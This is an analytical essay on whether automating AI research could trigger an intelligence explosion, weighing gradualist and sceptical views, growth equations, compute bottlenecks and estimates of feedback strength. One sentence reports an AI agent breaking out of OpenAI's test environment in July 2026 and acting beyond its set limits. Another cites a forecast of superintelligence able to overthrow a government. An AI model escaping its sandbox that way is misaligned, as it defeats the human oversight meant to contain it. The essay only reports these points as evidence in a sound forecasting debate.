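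A weaker form of Sotala's reasoning does apply to runaway progress, because more than one combination of abilities might be enough to automate AI research. One system might make up for poor judgement about experiments by running a great many of them, while another might run few but choose them very well. The threshold would therefore not be a single level of any one ability. Both systems would still have to cover every essential step somehow, so weak links would remain a problem.

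A composite score is a poor way to find a threshold like this. A system with full marks for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, and working memory, and nothing for the other five abilities, would score 50. So would a system with half marks for everything. The first might come much closer to automating AI research, which rarely depends on hearing, although its lack of long-term memory could still stop it. A score could locate the threshold only if it weighted each ability by how much the research depends on it, and nobody knows those weights. Hendrycks and colleagues do not use their score for this purpose. They define "Recursive AI", which carries out all of AI R&D without people, as a separate milestone that could arrive before or after AGI.

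## The case that there is no threshold

People who say AI will cross no threshold may mean one of two things. Gradualists expect AI to speed up progress enormously but without a sudden jump, because each system will follow a slightly weaker one that could already do almost as much. Sceptics expect the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research to fade before it produces an intelligence explosion. A gradualist can still think superintelligence is a year away, which few sceptics would accept.

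Gradualists and sceptics can both accept that AI already helps to build AI. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects that help to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but no fast takeoff. The two groups need different evidence. A smooth curve fits gradualism whether it bends upwards or flattens, but the sceptics' view requires it to stop bending upwards at some point.

### A gradual takeoff can be fast

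The best-known gradualist is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He concluded that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first, and that this version will already transform the world.

Christiano also made a testable forecast. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected it to double within four years before it first doubled in a single year. Annual growth would rise from under 3 percent to about 19 percent before reaching 100 percent. Writers call this a "slow takeoff", although the world economy has never grown nearly so fast.

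The usual counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees are only slightly less capable than people in many respects, but they don't build rockets at all. Evolution did not select for the ability to build rockets, though, while AI companies sell or use each improvement as soon as they have it, so they are more likely to produce useful intermediate versions.

In a November 2026 podcast interview, Christiano gave a one in three chance that, unless somebody slows development, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). This estimate is compatible with gradualism about abilities, since weaker systems have come before stronger ones throughout. It fits less well with his economic forecast that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a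 year, there would have been no time for the four-year doubling. The intermediate systems have appeared as he predicted, but so far they have changed programming and mathematics much more than the world economy.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and a child who grows up without human company never develops normal human abilities. People with exceptionally high IQs also do not gain exceptional power over the world. In Chollet's view, the main limit on human intelligence is now the environment, so a better brain alone would achieve little.

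In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs some experience, but said this doesn't show that it needs a lot. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than people, with no human games to copy. He also argued that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people show little about what another design could do.

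Since then, language models have weakened this part of Chollet's case. He described AI systems as "hyper specialized", which was accurate in 2017, but one model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss law. Such a model also learns human culture from text, without having a childhood or a body.

But AI has improved fastest where people could give it a suitable environment. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that AI has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years where people can check its answers and let it practise thousands of times. Patel uses this to argue that AI research is next. The same pattern also supports Chollet's claim that surroundings determine the pace of improvement, since somebody has to build a practice environment for each new skill.

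Chollet also argued that science improves itself without explosive progress. He wrote that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. Researchers had ever more tools, he wrote, but also needed ever longer training. In an interview clip titled *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that self-improvement is real but argued that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

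Yudkowsky replied that world GDP has grown exponentially for a long time. This counts against Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, but it is less relevant to science, because GDP also rises when there are more people. Yudkowsky mostly agreed that recent science had progressed at a steady pace. He blamed human bureaucracies for this but gave no evidence.

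A better reply is that even if science kept a steady pace while the number of scientists rose slowly, a much faster rise in research effort could make it accelerate. Copies of an AI researcher could supply that rise. The AI results of October 2026 mean that mathematics no longer fits Chollet's description of steady progress. But mathematics needs no laboratory, so these results are little evidence of how fast physics or medicine could advance.

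### Growth that fades

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes what Good said would happen next. He argues that Good gave a reason to expect that each machine could design a better one, but no reason to expect large improvements or a long series of them.

Thorstad points out that a singularity requires a lot of growth, since many supporters of the idea have in mind machines that surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow to call an explosion. In a model of Bostrom's, intelligence instead doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Similar curves have produced false predictions before. A well-known model from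 1960 extended the trend in world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the growth to fade. Ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks and physical limits cause further delay. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

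The philosopher David Chalmers defends the missing step in Good's argument with his "proportionality thesis" that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many people cleverer than Turing could not have designed a computer.

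A simple model from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, shows how every machine could improve its successor without causing an intelligence explosion. In this model, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so over a long time *T* it grows roughly as *T* × log *T*. When *T* goes from 100 to 1,000, intelligence rises about 15-fold, compared with 10-fold under linear growth.

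Thorstad's critics reply that in economic models such as Erdil and Besiroglu's, growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns. Thorstad claims only that supporters of the explosion hypothesis have not met the burden of proof, not that an explosion is impossible.

Thorstad's standard is also much more demanding than the one most people now use, because compressing years of progress into months requires far less growth than going from a mouse to a person. He concedes that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and AI slightly better than the best human researchers could be enough to transform AI research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes another possibility that he does not discuss, in which growth is faster than exponential but does not approach infinity in a finite time.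 For growth to do that, as in Bostrom's model, the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but also that each unit of it costs more than the last. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power. None has overwhelming evidence behind it, so METR could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Thorstad could answer that a one-year speed-up, like Chalmers's example, is only a single point on the curve.

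### From the laboratory to everyone else

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that any level of ability would have sudden effects. In *AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025), they compare AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could miss the first nuclear explosion, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. They don't expect AGI to be so easy to recognize or to have such immediate effects.

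People who argue that there is no threshold point mainly to the delay between a new method and its widespread use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes invention, which produces new methods, from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is an innovation. Diffusion took decades for electricity and computing because businesses had to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3 percent a year, and was remarkable mainly because that growth lasted for decades.

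The slow spread of AI through other industries is a good argument against a sudden economic transformation, but it applies much less to AI research, because an AI company's own engineers can use a better model almost immediately to help build the next one.

Kapoor and Narayanan give other reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, such as the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. They say they could be wrong, and they want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They think AI could reach AGI long before it could recursively improve itself, or the other way round. They therefore reject AGI as a threshold but allow that self-improvement might be one.

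They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They argue that people can choose to keep AI under supervision however capable it becomes. The agent that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 weakens this argument, because it was capable enough to act outside the limits people had set.

### How strong is the loop?

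The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology.

Naam compares scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, with METR's time horizons and OpenAI's data on its own research. He finds that progress has kept its pace only because companies have put in exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain that pace. According to Smith's summary, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, and that the overall rate of progress shows no sign of rising.

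The strength of the loop in Naam's estimate is roughly analogous to the neutron multiplication factor *k*. If the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach 1, its strength is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose a company does 10 percent more research by hiring people. At a strength of 0.2, the resulting improvement in AI adds another 2 percent, then 0.4 percent, and so on, for a total of 12.5 percent. At 0.1, the total is 11.1 percent. AI increases the gain from hiring, but progress stops speeding up when the hiring stops.

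Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, and each 10-point rise corresponds to a quadrupling of the time horizon. The index then rises linearly while the time horizon of the same systems grows exponentially. Thorstad's chess example has the same problem. Chess ratings have risen linearly, but each additional 400 points of lead over an opponent multiplies the odds of winning by about ten. Neither kind of scale is obviously the right one for measuring intelligence.

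This objection weakens Naam's estimate of the loop less, because the choice of scale cancels out over the whole loop. Suppose 10 percent more research raises the index by 1 point, and each point makes research 2 percent faster. The loop's strength is then 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. Rescaling the index so that the same gain counts as 10 points would mean each point makes research only 0.2 percent faster, which leaves the strength at 0.2. The estimate depends instead on how much improvements in AI speed up research, which METR calls the most uncertain relationship in its own model.

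The loop's strength can also change. Naam's estimate applies to a period when people still do much of the work. If automating the last few tasks matters most, as Amdahl's law suggests, the loop could become several times stronger within a few model generations.

In November Naam added newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). METR's trend, extrapolated to September 1, gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

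This gap is much larger than the factor of two or three that Redwood Research found between METR's tasks and ordinary company work. One reason may be that Naam compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation, not a direct measurement. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If a quarter were, no AI system could succeed on 80 percent of them. Short time horizons also don't prove that the loop is weak, since a tool that reliably does 12-minute jobs can save an engineer much of a day.

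METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This is the main evidence against Naam's claim that there is no acceleration. Naam points out that his own data include little from Anthropic, and that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. So events since September have weakened his claim about acceleration, but the companies' data now give more support to his other claim, that AI can't yet handle long pieces of research alone.

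### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" means. Good described a machine that designs another machine, while Bostrom, as quoted by Cunningham, described an AI that designs "an improved version of itself". In practice, a model produces code, data or experimental results, and some signal determines which of these go into the next model.

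Salvaggio's main concern is where that signal comes from. For mathematics and code, developers reward a model automatically when a program confirms its answer. He thinks this explains much of AI's recent improvement, which therefore doesn't show that models are improving at everything else they would need to build their successors. Many copies of one model also share the same training, so he expects their choice of tasks to converge if they learn only from each other.

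He supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design experiments, run them and judge the results. The human researchers then graded the work. The agents built the software competently but made poor use of feedback and kept going after an approach had clearly failed.

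One answer to Salvaggio's objection is that the "self" is the whole company, including its staff and customers. A company can improve itself without its models ever replacing human judgement, so the objection does not rule out rapid progress. But this progress would not be self-sustaining acceleration, because it would still depend on human labour and money from outside.

Whether AI can also take over the judgement depends on its research taste. The TasteVal results are evidence against Salvaggio on this point, at least for problems set by people. His argument is strongest where no automatic check exists, such as when researchers decide that a question isn't worth pursuing.

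### Markers without a jump

Gradualists can still accept that some dates matter. Toner (2026) recommends that anyone who predicts a sudden change in AI name the milestone that will trigger it and explain why. Toner suggests fully automated AI R&D as one option. A gradualist might choose an earlier milestone, such as when AI starts contributing more to AI progress than people do.

That date needs a definition because AI and people work together. If people alone make progress at a speed of 1, AI alone at *a*, and both together at *u*, then losing the AI would slow progress by *u* − 1, and losing the people would slow it by *u* − *a*. Losing the AI would slow progress more only when *a* is above 1, so AI contributes more than people once it could do the research faster alone than they could.

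This comparison does not depend on the value of *u*. Suppose *u* is 2 and AI alone could manage only a tenth of the human speed. Losing the people would lower the speed by 1.9 and losing the AI would lower it by only 1, so the people would still contribute more, even though losing the AI would halve the speed. The AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also compares AI alone with people alone, is very close to *a* = 1.

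A gradualist would expect nothing special on that date, since *a* would pass smoothly from 0.9 to 1.1. A sceptic could accept the date too, because AI could outperform every human researcher while new ideas became scarce even faster. A loop strength of 1 would be a threshold in a fuller sense, because beyond it progress could keep speeding up without further outside help. Crossing it need not involve a jump, so Christiano could accept it as a threshold and remain a gradualist.

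Some of the disagreement is now about probabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Both thought even a 20 percent chance was high enough to require a plan.

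## Would automated AI research keep accelerating by itself?

If AI systems did all AI research and had no new chips, each improvement in their software would provide more or better AI researchers, but the next improvement would be harder to find. Progress would speed up if the workforce grew faster than the difficulty, and slow down if it didn't keep up. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over which of these would happen.

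Economists have a standard equation for this kind of race, with a definite threshold. The equation assumes that AI already does all the tasks that are hard to automate. Even then, nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold AI research would be on.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

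*A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much a company can get out of a given amount of compute, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *E* is the effective amount of research labour, human or AI. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

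Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

With a fixed staff, growth slows as software gets better. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. Companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

Full automation changes the equation because better software then enlarges the workforce. Chan and colleagues write this as *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. If *A* measures how efficiently AI systems run, proportional growth is a safe assumption, since software that needs half the compute lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *A* instead measures how efficiently a company trains new models, better software produces more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues must then assume that the effective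 number of researchers still rises in proportion to *A*, which they call potentially questionable.

Substituting *kA* for *E* gives

growth rate = (*kA*)^λ ÷ *A*^β = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).

The growth rate now rises with *A* if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ ÷ β the returns to research effort, or *r*, so the threshold is at *r* = 1. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

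### Acceleration and fading in numbers

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Both values are averages of Ho and Whitfill's (2025) estimates for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the previous one.

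They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long training efficiency now takes to double through better software. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

By the same calculation, if β stays at 1.01 and *r* is 0.73, each doubling takes about 21 percent longer than the last.

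| Time taken (months) | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Sixth doubling | 1.2 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| All nine doublings | 17 | 40.5 | 98 |

Software improves 512-fold in all three columns, but it takes about a year and a half in one and eight years in another.

These figures assume that research starts at today's pace, but *r* doesn't measure the starting pace. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones might cause a sudden jump in pace before any acceleration or fading began. If the jump made the first doubling ten times as fast, a company with *r* at 0.73 would complete all nine doublings in about ten months, sooner than a company with *r* at 1.39 that started from today's pace. A fading loop could therefore still produce several years of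 progress in one year.

The 17 months also depend on the difference between λ and β, which determines how quickly acceleration builds up, while *r* is their ratio. Halving both exponents leaves *r* at 1.39 but lengthens the time to a tenfold pace from 17 months to 32. Ho and Whitfill warn that their data are not enough to determine the exponents separately. They also regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. The example is therefore better evidence that progress might accelerate than of how soon it would do so.

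### Estimating *r* from the past

Ho and Whitfill wrote their study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. They compared research effort with results in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. If doubling research effort doubles software quality, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples software quality, *r* is 2.

They used the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for research effort. They measured results with existing estimates of how quickly software had reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The central values of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

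The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields start below it, at 0.73 and 0.38, where the acceleration would fade.

Papers are a poor measure of what happens inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute made up about two-thirds of research costs. With that weighting, OpenAI's research inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts *r* at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

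Growth in compute probably biases the historical estimates of *r* upward. The stock of chips grew throughout the period, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from more computing power. Some ideas also yield large gains only at large scale. For example, the transformer greatly outperforms older designs in large training runs but has only a small advantage in small ones. If the number of AI researchers grew while the stock of chips stayed the same, *r* would be lower than in the past.

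Other flaws could make the true value higher. Language models use residual connections, which help information pass through a deep network. The idea came from computer vision, so a count of papers about language leaves out the research behind it. If research outside the field grew more slowly than research within it, total effort rose less than the count did, and each unit of effort achieved more than estimated. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools.

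More fundamentally, the equation includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would hardly change the world. Conversely, one exceptional AI researcher might find what a million mediocre ones would miss. If greater intelligence helps research much more than greater numbers do, the equation understates the feedback. But software improvements may have raised intelligence much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r*.

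Economists have tested such equations mostly on industries in which inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster. Applied to such rapid growth, these equations imply that an unlimited supply of researchers would make unlimited progress almost at once, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of software limits the progress that additional researchers can make. This version is more realistic, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

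### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the equation above, a company with a fixed stock of chips can keep speeding up its research just by adding researchers. That is plausible if researchers can replace some experiments with more thought, for instance by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones, but wrong if they would soon have nothing to do but wait for results.

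Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the threshold depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily extra labour makes up for scarce compute. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, the available compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

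They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research costs rose. Businesses do this when one input can easily replace another. The resulting estimate of σ is about 2.58.

The result reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. A company with enough research compute for ten such experiments can still run only ten after getting ten times as many chips if its largest training runs also become ten times bigger. Because the largest runs grew quickly, the cost of one experiment near that scale rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at about zero, which means that extra researchers add nothing unless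 the number of experiments grows too.

Better algorithms alone don't remove this limit. They make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion, so the company can still run only the same number of experiments.

Neither estimate is firm, since Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of experiments near the largest scale constant, which is a serious weakness in an estimate of how companies adjust that number. The optimistic result also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

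Ho and Whitfill also consider a case between the two, where σ is exactly 1. Extra labour then always helps, but compute still accounts for two-thirds of the response, so only a third of the growth in labour becomes growth in research effort. They therefore divide *r* by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

A compute bottleneck could still allow a very large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, which is low enough for compute to limit progress. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as before, after which it would stop accelerating.

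Further acceleration may therefore depend on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. But researchers already use trends from very small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research might improve these predictions.

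The history of AI research may also be a poor guide to what is possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but suggest this may be because companies kept making their runs larger and so had little reason to look for methods that work well with less computing power. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods, as academics with small budgets do now. It is unknown whether enough of them exist.

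### How short can each cycle get?

In the worked example, the doubling times keep shrinking after the ninth doubling. The tenth takes 0.4 months and the eleventh 0.3, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. On a graph, the curve has a vertical asymptote at that date, a line it approaches ever more steeply, so it rises dramatically in the last few months. Nobody expects software of infinite quality, and Chan and colleagues say that *r* must fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

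The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an asymptote is much harder to reach than the equation suggests. In the equation, software improves continuously and every gain immediately helps produce the next, but real AI systems improve in steps. AI researchers devise an improvement, the company builds it into a new system, and that system starts work on its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

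If the generation time is always six months, there are only four generations in two years. Four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, even if each is much larger than the last. The same is true whenever the generation time has a minimum, because only finitely many generations can then take place before any given date.

Generation times have to approach zero quickly to produce an asymptote. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + …, which never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. If instead the second takes 12 ÷ 2 months, the third 12 ÷ 3, the fourth 12 ÷ 4 and so on, the times also approach zero, but so slowly that their total rises without limit. The thousandth generation finishes after about 90 months.

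The size of the improvements matters little. If infinitely many generations fit into two years, the curve has an asymptote even if each generation adds only the same small amount. Otherwise, there is no asymptote, however quickly the improvements grow from one generation to the next.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can come close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Designing a better way to train models from scratch takes months, and developing new machines for making chips can take decades.

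In the worked example, the third doubling of software quality takes only 2.6 months, but the longest training runs now take three months or more. At the pace of the ninth doubling, software quality would double nearly six times during one three-month run. The later doublings could therefore happen this fast only if training runs become much shorter or most improvements don't need a new run.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that better algorithms have repeatedly made experiments and training runs more efficient, so future improvements could keep shortening them. But a company has to choose whether to use an efficiency gain to finish sooner or to train a better model in the same time. Ord accepts that training could become much faster but expects training time to reach some minimum.

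In his sketch of what might happen then, AI progress starts at its present, human-driven exponential rate. As AI takes over research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much steeper rate, and it finally levels off as improvements run out. Progress therefore accelerates by itself for a while but never approaches a vertical asymptote.

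Ord does not find this reassuring, because even if automation only made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

His analysis also implies that an estimate of *r* from a few years of data cannot show whether growth will reach an asymptote, because that depends on the curve's whole future course. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the third is faster than exponential, but it would never reach an asymptote if the pattern continued. Some measures can also reach infinity without an explosion. A system that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

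### How feedback strengths combine

Self-sustaining acceleration needs no growth in outside inputs. Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and their condition for it applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that also covers the present mixture of people and AI.

Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in the process by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities within a loop gives the loop's strength. For example, if algorithms that are 1 percent better make AI 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability makes research 0.3 percent faster, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6.

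Better algorithms also affect the next discovery directly, either by giving researchers more to build on or by using up the easy ideas. The strengths of separate feedback loops add together, so if this direct effect has a strength of 0.2, the total is 0.8. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total is above 1.

Chan and colleagues' example fits this rule. The direct effect is 1 − β, or −0.01, because existing discoveries slightly hinder new ones. The loop through the AI workforce has a strength of λ, or 1.40. They add up to 1.39, which is above the threshold.

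Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which AI companies can spend on more chips and data to improve their AI further. These financial loops could push the total above 1 when the software loop alone is too weak, but they are slower, so Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their main calculation.

Any of these strengths can change, so an acceleration may turn out to be a short "growth spurt". The logic of Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI can improve only one of two training steps that each use half the compute, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

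The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting ever better at optimising training code but having little effect on most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

### How near is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough attempt to measure the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They multiply *r* by the effect of one more ECI point on research effort and by the effect of better algorithms on the ECI.

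They set *r* at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, based on the relation between models' training compute and their scores. With these values, acceleration is self-sustaining if each ECI point increases research effort by at least 15 percent. An extra 15 percent of effort makes software about 15 percent more efficient, which raises the next model's score by about one point, and the cycle repeats.

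Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use a longer period. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. On these figures, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs, far more than the 10 to 20 percent that Naam's estimate implies.

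Even 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues believe the engineers overestimated their gains. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a twofold gain would come to just 4 percent per point. Human labour is also only one input to research, so making engineers four times as productive increases total research effort by less than fourfold.

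But an average can understate recent gains. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, each would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of an extra point has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold depends on *r*. Each point needs to add only about 11 percent if *r* is 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' example, but 31 percent if *r* is 0.5. The assumption that *r* is 1 may already be out of date, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster and software progress has not kept up, *r* is lower than 1.

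One experiment suggests that adding AI labour stops helping fairly soon. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found early improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors made much steadier progress, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents may have picked the easy improvements and lacked ideas for harder ones, in which case more copies of them would not help, though more capable agents might.

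Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper describe its calibration as "very loose" in a note on it. The calibration supports the view that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it is much too rough to predict when that might change. Companies have seen faster progress since then, but that alone doesn't show whether the loop has become self-sustaining, because they were also adding chips and staff.

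### Data that could narrow the range

Much of the uncertainty comes from facts that only AI companies know. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. They also ask how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Spending on running those systems shows how large the AI workforce has become, but there are almost no public figures for it.

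A survey could help show whether compute is a bottleneck. Managers would estimate how much more progress their teams would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, compute is not a tight limit. A company could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more compute or more labour, and could keep the cost down by using AI agents as the extra labour.

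Ord would add generation times to the list, especially for the main training of new models and the reinforcement learning that follows. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report figures like these, because voluntary reports have been incomplete and hard to compare.

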